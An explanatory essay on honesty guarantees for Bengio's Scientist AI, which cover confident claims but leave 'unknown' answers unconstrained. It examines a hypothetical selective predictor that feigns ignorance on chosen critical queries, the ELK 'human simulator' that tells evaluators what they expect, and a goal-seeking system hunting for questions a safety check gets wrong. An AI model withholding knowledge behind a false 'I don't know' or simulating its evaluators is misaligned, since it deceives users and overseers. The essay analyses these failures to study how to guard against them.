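# Honesty guarantees that cover confident claims but leave abstention unconstrained

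## Confident answers, uncertain answers and "I don't know"

An honesty guarantee for an AI system is a promise that the system's statements are true, or at least that they match what the system has worked out. Some of these guarantees cover only confident statements. A user can rely on an answer of "true" or "false", but the guarantee doesn't cover "I don't know". A guarantee of this kind is central to Scientist AI, a research programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero to build the system.

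In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in November 2025, Bengio acknowledged this asymmetry. People can trust the system when it says with high confidence that something is true or false, but they learn nothing about the matter when it says it does not know, even though it may have the answer. The published summary of the talk reads, "It may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie." Bengio added that the promise is asymptotic, meaning that it comes closer to holding fully as data and computing power grow. Abstention here means any case in which a system gives no substantive answer, whether it outputs "I don't know", "unknown" or nothing.

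### From probabilities to "true", "false" and "unknown"

The core of Scientist AI is a predictor, a program that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the example statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and the predictor returns 0.05. Chatbots also compute probabilities, but they estimate which words are likely to come next, and people write plenty of false sentences. LawZero would therefore sort the training text first, labelling proven theorems, direct measurements and the outputs of executed code as facts, and everything else as a record that somebody said it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of people who write that the Earth is flat. The predictor would treat their sentences as evidence about the writers, and would still have to estimate separately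 whether the Earth is flat.

The predictor should return the Bayesian posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule gives when a prior (the probability before seeing the evidence) is combined with the data. Suppose the statement is "the 8:10 train is late today", and the train is late on 20% of days. This morning it is snowing, which happens on 50% of the days when the train is late and 10% of the days when it is punctual. Late, snowy days make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 of all days and punctual, snowy days 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the posterior is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. Then the departure board shows a delay, as it does for 90% of late trains and 1% of punctual ones, whatever the weather. The posterior rises to about 0.99.

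*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a confidence classifier to turn such numbers into plain answers. The classifier is a probability predictor with two thresholds. It answers "true" when the probability is close enough to 1, "false" when it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. With thresholds at 0.95 and 0.05, it answers "unknown" about the train based on the snow, and "true" once the board is in view.

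Even a sincere "unknown" loses information, since it covers every probability from 0.05 to 0.95, and a traveller would act differently at 0.10 than at 0.90. Bengio proposes asking about the probability itself. "The posterior probability that the train is late lies between 0.5 and 0.6" is a definite mathematical claim once the prior and the data are fixed. A predictor with enough computing power could answer "true" to it even though it remains uncertain whether the train is late.

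Scientist AI has a second way of giving no answer. Before releasing a number, the software around the predictor estimates how much the release would add to the risk of a harm the designers have named. If the estimate is above a set limit, the user gets the symbol "noprediction" instead. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but the software withholds this figure because it estimates a 30% chance that releasing it would lead to harm. Unlike "unknown", which claims ignorance or at least will be read that way by most people, "noprediction" makes no claim about what the predictor knows.

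Calibration does not prevent a predictor from withholding what it knows. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration as agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the statements that a calibrated predictor rates at 0.7, about 70% turn out to be true. If the train is late on 20% of days, a forecaster who ignores the snow and the board and says 0.2 every morning is perfectly calibrated. With the thresholds above, this forecaster would answer "unknown" every day. An inspector who only compared stated probabilities with outcomes would not detect that the forecaster had withheld everything useful. Reporting the posterior is a stricter requirement, because on a morning like the one just described the posterior is 0.99.

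People sometimes understate their confidence on purpose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, gives the example of a football pundit who makes underconfident predictions to avoid losing credibility on the off chance of being wrong.

### Truth, belief and two ways to fail

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two properties that everyday talk of honesty often conflates. A system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it believes what it states. A passenger who trusts a faulty departure board and reports a delay is honest but wrong. A passenger who believes the train is on time and invents a delay to excuse missing a meeting is dishonest, even if the train turns out to be delayed. Evans and colleagues prefer to set standards for truthfulness, because people can check a statement against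 the world without looking inside the system, and because a rule that required only honesty would give a system that benefits from a falsehood an incentive to believe it.

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" in a third sense. They call a predictor honest if its outputs are calibrated and non-strategic. The prior, the data and the class of models determine the outputs, and the effects of giving one answer or another do not influence them. Such a predictor can still be mistaken, for instance because the data are thin or the prior is bad.

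Definitions that depend on belief need some way to find out what a system believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) has fairly encouraging evidence on this. The researchers inferred a model's belief about each case from many of its responses, then measured how much of that belief's predictive power they could recover from one stated probability. They recovered over 90% for the best models and much less for weak ones. But this method compares one response with the model's other responses, so a model that hid the same fact in all of them would look just as sincere.

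An agent's beliefs also don't determine whether it should answer or say "I don't know". In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) count an answer as honest if it names the value that the agent considers most probable. Suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to three possible causes of a delay. By this definition, it answers honestly when it names the first. A confidence classifier with the same probabilities would say "unknown" about each cause. Neither response is a lie, but they reflect different views of whether a listener is owed a best guess or only claims that the agent has good grounds to be confident in.

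A confidence classifier can depart from the posterior in two ways. Given only the snow, it might answer "true" even though the posterior probability is only 0.56. Given the board, it might answer "unknown" even though the probability is 0.99, which is enough to justify "true". This second error is withheld knowledge if the system could have given the confident answer. Bengio's promise covers only unfounded confidence, as does the formal property behind it, epistemic caution, which means rarely being confident when the posterior does not support it.

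Logicians make the same distinction for proof systems. A proof system is sound if it proves only truths and complete if it proves every truth in its domain, so a system that proves nothing is sound. Evans and colleagues draw this comparison and observe that an AI system that has no beliefs and makes no statements is trivially truthful and honest.

They therefore want developers to make it more likely both that whatever the system states is true and that it would state a given truth if asked. But the standard they propose for enforcement covers only falsehoods and lets a system stay silent. They also describe a broader ideal that includes being open about the limits of one's knowledge, which is where an "I don't know" would fall, but they set it aside because nobody can yet say precisely what would count as meeting it.

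### The problem that the asymmetry was meant to ease

Bengio settles for half of the ideal because the whole has proved very hard to achieve. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its trainers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem using the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people like. Some sequences produce good footage by tampering with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the model must in some sense have registered the tampering, so the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

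The obvious method is to add a component that answers questions, called the reporter, and train it on easy cases where people are sure of the right answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One is the direct translator, which expresses the model's conclusions in human terms, and the other is the human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. When the tampering is too clever for any person to spot, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

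Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem that formalizes this worry. If the evaluator who marks the answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, a training strategy that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern the agent can learn, every sufficiently capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

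Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI, though much depends on the meaning of "indifferent". Bengio and colleagues expect their training to favour the plain meaning of a statement, because a divergent hidden meaning would explain the data less compactly. They have not proved this and offer it as a premise for builders to test.

Bengio's partial answer is to train the classifier on statements whose truth or falsity is certain, most of which can be deduced from the data. The classifier then has to generalise to new statements. It may learn to affirm everything it can deduce, including by methods no person has found, or only what people would say can be deduced. In the second case, it answers "unknown" to some truths it could deduce. On this argument, it does not call a falsehood true in either case.

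The guarantee helps considerably in the SmartVault example. The human simulator's "the diamond is safe" is a confident falsehood, while under the guarantee the worst answer the owner should hear is "unknown". However, the argument depends on careful labels. The data must record that the camera showed a diamond and leave the predictor to estimate whether the diamond was there. If trainers labeled the diamond as present because it appeared in the footage, they would be teaching the human simulator's error.

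Bengio calls the result "not a complete solution" to ELK, but thinks it is enough for safety, because one can decline any action that the system does not judge harmless. Bengio and colleagues likewise claim only to mitigate the problem. They concede that internal representations that are never expressed in language could contain beliefs that no query can elicit. An outside observer therefore cannot tell why the predictor answered "unknown". The evidence may leave the matter open, the predictor may have lacked the computing power to work out the answer, or it may have worked out the answer without outputting it.

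### Counting answers and silences

Selective prediction studies systems that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 2 wrong has a coverage of 40% and a selective risk of 5%. One that answers 80 and gets 4 wrong has the same selective risk at twice the coverage. Terven and colleagues note that a system that always abstains has zero coverage and an undefined selective risk, because it gives no answers from which to calculate an error rate.

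A promise that confident answers are reliable limits selective risk, the error rate among the questions a system answers. It doesn't set a minimum for coverage, the share of questions answered, and coverage doesn't measure which questions went unanswered. Out of 100 questions, a system could answer 95 routine ones correctly and choose to abstain on the 5 that decide whether its owner goes ahead with a dangerous plan. It would keep the promise, with 95% coverage and no errors.

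## The formal guarantee and what satisfies it

Bengio and colleagues state the guarantee about confident answers as a condition on a predictor and the queries it receives. A query consists of a statement and a context, such as "the 8:10 train is late today" given that it is snowing. Q is the probability that the predictor returns for a query, and P is the Bayesian posterior for the same query. The condition counts only one kind of disagreement between Q and P.

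### The failure set

The definition has one adjustable number, ρ (rho), between 0 and 1. A query belongs to the failure set if Q is above 1 − ρ/2 while P is below 1 − ρ, or if Q is below ρ/2 while P is above ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a predictor is confident when it returns more than 0.95 or less than 0.05. A value above 0.95 is a failure if the posterior is below 0.90, and a value below 0.05 is a failure if the posterior is above 0.10.

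Given only the snow, the posterior for the late train was 0.56, so a predictor that returned 0.97 would fail on that query. A predictor that returned 0.93 would also be badly overconfident, but it would pass because 0.93 is below 0.95.

The gap between 0.90 and 0.95 is a tolerance, so a predictor may return 0.96 where the posterior is 0.91. Outside the failure set, "true" therefore means that the posterior is at least 0.90, which is short of certainty. An answer that follows a mistaken posterior does not count as a failure. When the answer is "unknown", the posterior may be anywhere from 0 to 1, even outside the failure set.

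A predictor has epistemic caution at level ρ if the share of queries in the failure set shrinks to zero as training continues. Bengio and colleagues measure this share over the queries the predictor receives in use. For a predictor at a fixed stage of training, they instead require the share to be at most ε.

The limit applies to failures as a share of all queries, so a predictor that seldom answers confidently can meet it more easily. Suppose a predictor receives 1,000 queries and gives unfounded confident answers to 10 of them, which meets a limit of 1%. Those 10 are 2% of its confident answers if it gave 500, but half of them if it gave only 20. Unless the predictor gives enough confident answers, the limit therefore doesn't protect a listener who relies on them.

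### From convergence to caution

The proof that Scientist AI will have this property depends on one assumption, that the predictor converges to the posterior "in probability". This means that a margin δ shrinks to zero as training continues, and so does the share of queries on which Q and P differ by more than δ. At any stage the predictor may still be far off on some queries, as long as such queries become rare.

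To prove this for ρ = 0.1, consider any query in the failure set. Either Q is above 0.95 and P is below 0.90, or Q is below 0.05 and P is above 0.10, so Q and P differ by more than 0.05. After enough training, δ is smaller than 0.05, so every failure has an error greater than δ. By assumption, the share of queries with errors greater than δ shrinks to zero, so the share of failures does too. The same argument works for other values of ρ, with ρ/2 in place of 0.05.

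Suppose that at some stage Q and P differ by more than 0.03 on 2% of queries. Then at most 2% of queries are failures. Knowing only that they differ by more than 0.08 on 2% of queries would not give an upper bound on the failure rate at ρ = 0.1, since a difference of 0.06 can already be a failure.

The guarantee depends almost entirely on its assumption. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that only the posterior minimises, but a unique minimum doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. They also give no convergence rate, so a developer can't use the proof to work out how much computing power would bring failures below 1%. They leave empirical tests of epistemic caution to future work. Such tests are awkward to design because they require comparison with the posterior, which experimenters can compute exactly only in small problems like the train example.

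The guarantee also depends on which queries the predictor receives. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on rare queries, and compare this with well-established scientific theories that fail when experiments test new conditions. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that neural networks will always make mistakes, and that a goal-seeking system trained separately could learn to find the questions that a safety check gets wrong. Such a search could make rare queries common, and the convergence assumption would have to hold for the new mix of queries.

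### Three predictors with an empty failure set

The table gives the outputs of three predictors for five statements. The first returns the posterior on every query. The second, a constant predictor, always returns 0.5. The third, a selective predictor, returns 0.5 on a set of queries that somebody has chosen and the posterior on all others. In the table, that set contains only the statement about the valve. The posteriors for the last two statements are invented.

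| Statement | Posterior | Constant predictor | Selective predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,919 is a prime number | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The Earth is flat | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| The 8:10 train is late today (the board shows a delay) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| The 8:10 train will be late a year from today | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| The plant's main valve will fail this year | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three predictors have an empty failure set, for these statements and any others. A predictor that equals the posterior can't be confident where the posterior is not. The constant predictor is never confident, because 0.5 lies between the two thresholds whatever the value of ρ. The selective predictor matches the posterior on some queries and the constant predictor on the rest, so it can't fail either. At ρ = 0.1, the posterior confidently answers four of the five statements, the selective predictor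 three, and the constant predictor none.

The constant predictor resembles a neural network at the start of training. Such networks usually compute a score called a logit, which a fixed formula converts into a probability, and a logit of zero corresponds to 0.5. Bengio and colleagues mention starting with logits near zero as a conservative choice because it avoids dangerously low estimates of harm. A network that starts this way has an empty failure set and can fail only after training makes it confident.

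Consequence invariance, another condition in the same paper, does not rule out abstaining either. It is meant to keep the predictor from favouring some outcomes over others. Roughly, if the prior treats two possible futures exactly alike, swapping them must not change the predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that constant predictors satisfy this condition. A selective predictor whose chosen set contained every question about one past event would also satisfy it, because the swaps do not change the past.

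### The mirror-image property

If we exchange Q and P in the definition, it describes what the selective predictor does wrong. At ρ = 0.1, a mirror-image failure is a query on which the posterior is above 0.95 and the predictor returns less than 0.90, or the posterior is below 0.05 and the predictor returns more than 0.10. In the table, the constant predictor has four such failures and the selective predictor has one, the valve. A predictor has the mirror-image property if the share of queries that are mirror-image failures shrinks to zero as training continues.

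The convergence assumption would give this property too. It limits the size of the difference between Q and P, whichever is more confident, so the same proof works with Q and P swapped. A selective predictor with a fixed chosen set violates the assumption if that set makes up, say, 1% of queries and the posterior on those queries is well away from 0.5. It satisfies the assumption only if the chosen queries become vanishingly rare in use.

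For statements that can be deduced from the data, Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough data and computing power, the predictor's answers of "true", "false" and "unknown" approach those that the posterior would give. A predictor that did this would rarely answer "unknown" when the posterior would give "true" or "false".

Bengio's public promise is weaker than the formal guarantee because he doubts that convergence extends to questions harder than the training data. People can label only the deductions that their own algorithms and computers reach, and the system may not go beyond those. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025) describes nested sets of statements that a classifier trained only on positive examples might learn to affirm, from the facts of human science up to all true facts. It calls such a classifier "epistemically correct" because its high-confidence claims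 would be trustworthy whichever set it learned.

This explains why the system might not affirm every truth it could reach. It is less clear why it wouldn't also affirm falsehoods. A classifier that affirmed every statement would also fit a training set of only positive examples. Negation rules out that extreme case, since a predictor that learns "the sample weighs 3 grams" has to reject "the sample does not weigh 3 grams". But the predictor could still assign a high probability to a plausible false theorem far beyond anything in the training data.

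For caution, it would be enough to assume that, on nearly all queries, whenever the predictor is confident, the value it returns is within δ of the posterior. This assumption is weaker than convergence and would still hold if the predictor answered "unknown" to hard questions. It is also much closer to what Bengio promises in the talk than the published assumption is. However, it would need its own defence, because a predictor that fails to converge on hard questions could just as easily be confident without grounds.

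The mirror-image property is too strict as a test for withheld knowledge. Suppose somebody multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the product. The product determines whether the smaller prime ends in 7, so the posterior, which ignores computing effort, is 0 or 1. A predictor that cannot factor the number should return about 0.25, since large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often. It then fails the mirror-image property even though it has withheld no knowledge.

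If the network does factor the number somewhere in its hidden layers but still returns 0.25, Q and P stay the same, so neither definition distinguishes the two cases. Bengio and colleagues accept that "such hidden knowledge does not violate the epistemic caution condition as defined."

### What silence costs in training

The training objective penalises abstention, although epistemic caution does not. The objective is a weighted average of losses on individual queries, and it reaches zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on all of them. Bengio wrote in Time's *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* that minimising it completely would give the uniquely correct conditional probabilities. This would rule out the constant and selective predictors. Real training stops earlier, though, so the size of the penalty for abstention when the loss is low but not zero matters.

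Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of loss open. Log loss is a natural choice for an example. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite a classifier trained with log likelihood as a case of learning without a preference, and training with log likelihood is equivalent to training with log loss. The log loss on a query is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true answer, measured in nats.

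Suppose a statement has a posterior of 0.99. A predictor that returns 0.99 loses 0.010 nats if the statement is true and 4.605 if it is false, so its expected loss is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.056. A predictor that abstains by returning 0.5 loses 0.693 either way. Abstaining therefore raises the expected loss on this query substantially, by about 0.64 nats. But if the predictor abstains on 1% of queries and returns the posterior on the rest, its average loss rises by only 0.006 nats.

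A harmless flaw can raise the average loss by about the same amount. Suppose all the statements have a posterior of 0.99, and a slightly underconfident predictor returns 0.974 every time. Its average loss is also between 0.006 and 0.007 nats above the minimum, yet it answers "true" to everything at ρ = 0.1. A developer who saw only the two averages could hardly distinguish it from a selective predictor that abstains on a chosen 1% of statements.

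In practice the developer would not see the 0.006 nats separately, because the measured loss also includes uncertainty that no predictor can remove. That uncertainty is 0.056 nats for a statement with a posterior of 0.99 and 0.686 nats for the train in the snow. Subtracting it would require knowing the posterior.

A low enough average loss would rule out widespread silence. At ρ = 0.1, the mirror-image failure with the smallest excess loss has a posterior of 0.95 and an output of 0.90, and it adds about 0.017 nats. If the average loss is less than 0.00017 nats above the minimum, mirror-image failures can make up at most 1% of the weight in training. The selective predictor's 0.006 nats is almost forty times that level. Even at that level, the limit applies only to the mix of queries used in training, which may contain few of the questions people later ask.

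Log loss also gives some support to Bengio's asymmetry. A predictor that returns 0.99 where the posterior is 0.5 loses 1.61 nats more than necessary, about two and a half times the excess loss from returning 0.5 where the posterior is 0.99. At 0.9999 the excess is 3.9 nats, and it grows without limit as the output approaches 1. Returning 0.5 never loses more than 0.693 nats. A network that cannot work out an answer therefore does better by staying near 0.5 than by guessing confidently. This is a reason to expect abstention rather than confident error on hard questions, provided that training includes enough of them for the network to learn this behavior.

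Developers can increase the penalty for abstaining on the most important queries by giving those queries more weight in training. Bengio and colleagues require training to give more than negligible weight to queries about the harm that the designers want to avoid. If the queries on which the selective predictor abstains carried 10% of the weight instead of 1%, abstaining would add 0.064 nats to the average loss. The added weight does not bias the answers, because the loss on each query is still lowest at the posterior.

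Weighting the possible answers, unlike weighting queries, distorts the classifier's output. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier which puts double weight on one class has a preference. If errors counted double on days when the train is late, the best output for a posterior of 0.56 that it will be late would be 1.12 / (1.12 + 0.44), or about 0.72. To discourage abstention without this distortion, developers have to weight queries instead, so they need to know in advance which queries are most important to answer.

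### Asking about the probability itself

For most questions people care about, the posterior is not close to 0 or 1. For example, it is usually uncertain whether an action will cause harm next year, and a guarantee about "true" and "false" answers is of little use when the right answer is "unknown". Bengio therefore turns to statements about the posterior, such as "the probability of harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95". These statements can also concern things nobody can observe directly, such as whether a witness intended to mislead a court.

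If the predictor's output is known to be within δ of the posterior, simple arithmetic is enough to evaluate a statement such as "the posterior lies between 0.90 and 0.95". Suppose δ is 0.01. An output of 0.93 puts the posterior between 0.92 and 0.94, so the statement is true. An output of 0.97 puts it between 0.96 and 0.98, so the statement is false. With an output of 0.945, the posterior could be 0.94 or 0.952, so the right answer is "unknown". In general, the answer is "true" when the output lies inside the interval by more than δ at both ends, which is possible only if the interval is wider than 2δ. With δ = 0.03, no output could establish that the posterior lies between 0.90 and 0.95.

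These answers are only as good as the value of δ, which Bengio and colleagues take from the same convergence assumption. They allow a small probability that the error exceeds δ on a given query, and expect it to fall as computing power grows. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would also put a confidence interval around each probability to estimate how reliable its answers are, and could reject a question if its answer seemed unreliable. So "unknown" returns at this level whenever the error is too large for the interval, or the system estimates that it is.

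The selective predictor can also return 0.5 without any such reason. The posterior probability that the valve fails is 0.98, so the interval statement "the posterior probability that the valve fails lies above 0.95" is true, and a predictor with unlimited computing power would give it a probability of 1. If the selective predictor's chosen set includes both this statement and the original one, it returns 0.5 for both, and its failure set is still empty. Asking about the probability of the interval statement would only add another query to the chosen set.

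A predictor can also withhold information less obviously, by being confident only about wide intervals. For the valve, the statement "The posterior lies between 0.01 and 0.99" is true, so a confident "true" satisfies the guarantee, but the plant's owner learns almost nothing. The owner could try to narrow the range by asking whether the posterior is below 0.5, then below 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. Four answers of "false" would place it at 0.9375 or higher. But a predictor could answer "false" to the first question and "unknown" to the other three without saying anything false, and the owner would know only that the probability is at least 0.5.

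Interval statements narrow what an "unknown" can mean. Inconclusive evidence can explain an "unknown" about whether the valve will fail, but not one about the posterior itself. An "unknown" about the posterior means that the predictor either could not compute it accurately enough or did so and did not report the result.

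## What makes an "I don't know" false

"I don't know" is a statement about the speaker's knowledge. If a passenger asks a station clerk whether the 8:10 is late and the clerk says "I don't know", the answer is false only if the clerk knows, whether or not the train is late. Similarly, if users take an AI system's "unknown" as a report of ignorance, it is false when the system knows the answer, even though it makes no claim about what they asked.

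Whether an "I don't know" is false depends on what counts as knowing. A speaker may say it because no answer seems probable enough, working one out would take too much effort, they can't put the answer into words, or they would rather not say.

### When no answer is probable enough

Friedl and colleagues list several ways to interpret a question about something uncertain. Someone who asks a football referee whether a player was offside may want to know whether the referee believes it, how probable the referee thinks it is, or what the referee's best guess is. "I don't know" can be a true reply to the question about belief. It is a poor reply to the other two, because a referee who puts the chance at 60% has both a probability and a best guess.

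Whether a speaker believes an answer also depends on a threshold. On the snowy morning when the 8:10 had a 56% chance of being late, "I don't know" was true at a threshold of 95% but false at 50%. A doctor who is 97% sure of a diagnosis might say "I don't know" before an operation that requires 99% certainty, but the same words would mislead a patient who only wants to hear what is probably wrong. A speaker who can choose the threshold after hearing the question can make almost any "I don't know" true. Fixing the threshold in advance, as a confidence classifier does, prevents this. "I don't know" is then false if the speaker gives any answer a probability above the threshold.

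Whether "I don't know" is false depends on the probability the speaker actually assigns. Friedl and colleagues describe a referee whose linesmen are always right, but who believes that somebody has bribed them. In their example he ignores a correct report and makes the wrong call. If he said "I don't know" instead, he would be telling the truth, because he is uncertain, even though a referee who understood how reliable the linesmen are would be certain. Similarly, a predictor that answers "unknown" where the Bayesian posterior is 0.98 may have misjudged the evidence rather than said something false about itself.

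### When the answer takes too much work

You can find out whether 7,919 is prime by dividing it by each prime number up to 83, which takes 23 divisions. Somebody with time for only ten will find no divisor and can truthfully say "I don't know". If somebody has time for 30 but gives up after ten, "I don't know" is true if it means "I haven't worked it out", but false if it means "I can't work it out in the time you gave me". After all 23 divisions, it is false in both senses.

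An "I don't know" is harder to judge when the speaker gave up early. An official may leave a report unopened so as to truthfully deny knowing its contents. A listener who wants to rule this out has to ask for effort as well as honesty, for instance by specifying how many divisions to try when factoring a number. For AI systems, the equivalent is an agreed amount of computation. Friedl and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world, so no agent in their framework fails to find an answer for lack of computing power.

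### When the knowledge has no words

A witness to a robbery may be unable to describe the robber's face and still pick the right photograph out of twenty. If she says "I don't know what he looked like", she is right that she can't describe him, but her statement is false if remembering his face well enough to recognize it counts as knowing. Most people would call her sincere, and the sensible response is to show her photographs.

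Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its camera and LiDAR (laser-ranging) data to an operator. The operator can't interpret the laser points, so the drone's AI may have a much better idea of the shapes nearby. Suppose the AI reliably steers around glass doors but has no concept of a glass door in its model of the world. It could truthfully answer "I don't know" to a question about glass doors, because it has no belief about them as such. The same answer to "Is there an obstacle ahead?" would be false. Friedl and colleagues set such mismatches aside by assuming that the agent and its questioners share variables. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

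A network that factors a large number in its hidden layers but still returns 0.25 is harder to judge. It can interpret the question, and the answer exists somewhere inside it. But if the network cannot get that answer to its output, "unknown" accurately describes what it can answer. Epistemic caution permits this case, and it doesn't count as withheld knowledge either, because that term covers only what a system could answer with confidence.

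### When the speaker will not say

If the clerk knows that the train is late and could easily say so, but says "I don't know" to avoid an argument, the clerk is feigning ignorance and the statement is false. Agreeing on a different threshold or time limit would not make it true, because the clerk already has the answer and is sure of it.

Convention can change what "I don't know" means. A woman who has bought her husband a birthday present may answer his questions with "No idea!" and a grin, and he understands that she is refusing to tell him. A company could similarly state in its documentation that "unknown" means "no answer, for whatever reason". The output would then no longer be false, but even a user who had read the documentation couldn't tell ignorance from refusal. LawZero uses a separate symbol, "noprediction", when the software blocks a release, which distinguishes those cases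 from ignorance.

The clerk can withhold the answer in other ways, which differ in what the clerk asserts and what the passenger can learn.

| Response | Example | What the clerk asserts | What the passenger can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feigned ignorance | "I don't know." | That the clerk lacks the answer, which is false | Nothing unusual |
| Open refusal | "I'm not allowed to say." | That a rule forbids an answer | That somebody else may be able to help |
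| Evasion | "The 7:50 was on time." | Something true about another train | That the question is still open, with some attention |
| Silence | The clerk keeps typing. | Nothing | That there is no answer, though not why |

Openly refusing to answer can reveal the answer, which makes feigned ignorance tempting. If a clerk refuses to say whether trains are late only when they are, passengers can infer the delay from the refusal. To keep the secret without lying, the clerk also has to refuse when they're on time.

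Bengio's summary, that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, fits open refusal and silence, but it doesn't fit feigned ignorance if "unknown" counts as a statement about the system. The formal guarantee avoids this conflict because it covers only the statement in the query. A user could submit a new query about the system's own state, such as "This predictor has computed a probability above 0.95 that the valve will fail". If the evidence made that statement near certain, a confident "false" would count as a failure under the guarantee, but another "unknown" would not.

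### How the law treats evasion and false forgetting

American courts have had to decide which of these responses amount to lying under oath. The federal perjury statute applies to a witness who wilfully states something material that he does not believe to be true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court considered whether that includes a true statement meant to mislead.

Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified at a bankruptcy hearing about what assets his company had and where they were. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no, which was true by then. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was also true, but he had held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, with deposits and checks of more than $180,000. A jury convicted him of perjury,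 and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction.

Chief Justice Burger accepted that Bronston's reply implied, perhaps intentionally, that he had never had a personal account. But the statute covers what a witness states. A reply that doesn't address the question should alert the lawyer, who could have exposed this evasion with one more question. Burger also worried that witnesses would be afraid to testify if juries could convict them for intending to mislead.

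The trial judge had given the jury another example, in which a person enters a store 50 times in a day but says "five times" when asked how often. Burger doubted that this answer was "even 'technically true'", because an answer has to be judged by the question it responds to. The answer also gives the questioner no hint that anything is missing.

A false "I don't remember" is more like "five times" than like Bronston's reply. It responds directly to the question, and a further question is of little use because the witness can repeat the answer. Courts treat it as possible perjury. In 1960, Joseph Nicoletti, who ran a restaurant in Chicago, testified for the defence at the tax trial of Anthony Accardo, who had deducted car expenses as a beer salesman. Nicoletti said he had ordered beer from Accardo. Under cross-examination, he said he did not recall two FBI agents interviewing him the year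 before. The agents testified that he had told them then that he didn't know Accardo.

The trial judge told the jury to decide whether Nicoletti knew he was speaking falsely when he said he did not recall the interview, and the jury convicted him of perjury. The appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Nicoletti* (1963), with Judge Major writing the opinion. Perjury cases usually require two witnesses, or one witness and corroborating evidence, to prove that a statement was false. Nobody can directly witness what another person remembers, so Major held that circumstantial evidence was enough. Nicoletti had remembered well while he was helping the defence, but said he could not remember when the questions became awkward.

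According to *Perjury Cases*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, prosecutors must prove that the witness once knew the fact and still remembered it while testifying. They can point to a short interval between the event and the testimony, the witness's memory of other events from the same time or earlier, or a mention of the event shortly before or after the testimony.

Charles Battaglia told a grand jury that his heart medication had impaired his memory, and a trial judge ordered him confined until he answered 55 written questions without evasion. On appeal in *Battaglia*, Judge Goodwin (1981) held that falsely claiming to forget counts as refusing to testify. Otherwise a witness could escape the duty to give evidence with even a transparently false "I don't remember." But the court vacated the order because the trial judge had made Battaglia prove that he had forgotten. A witness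 has to offer some explanation, and "I don't remember" can be enough, since someone who has forgotten an event has no details to add. The burden of proof then falls on the government, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that the witness does remember.

*Bronston* is a weak argument for tolerating evasion by AI systems. Burger himself noted that the law is stricter about misleading but true statements in fraud, where the speaker selects and arranges what to tell, than in court, where lawyers largely control the testimony. Someone asking a chatbot for medical advice is closer to a fraud victim than to a cross-examining lawyer, and may not know which follow-up question to ask. The cases on witnesses who falsely claim not to remember apply more directly, though their evidence depends on how human memory fades. An auditor of an AI system would need other evidence, such as the system's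 correct answer to the same question in another setting.

### What AI companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that bear on false claims of ignorance. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company aims for Claude to be exceptionally helpful while avoiding deceptive actions. A passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* explains that as AI systems gain influence, people need to be able to trust what these systems tell them "both about themselves and about the world". When a model says "I don't know", it makes a claim about itself, so a false one would undermine this trust.

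Mowshowitz also lists the document's components of honesty, which include being truthful, transparent, forthright and non-deceptive. In the ordinary senses of these words, feigned ignorance by the clerk is untruthful and deceptive, while an open refusal is neither, although it may be less than forthright.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mainly of direct instructions to the company's models. OpenAI has since revised it and describes the changes in its *Model Release Notes*. A September 2025 update changed how models should refuse, which OpenAI expected to make their responses around safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. The August 18, 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A model that claimed it couldn't do something it could would not be following that heading.

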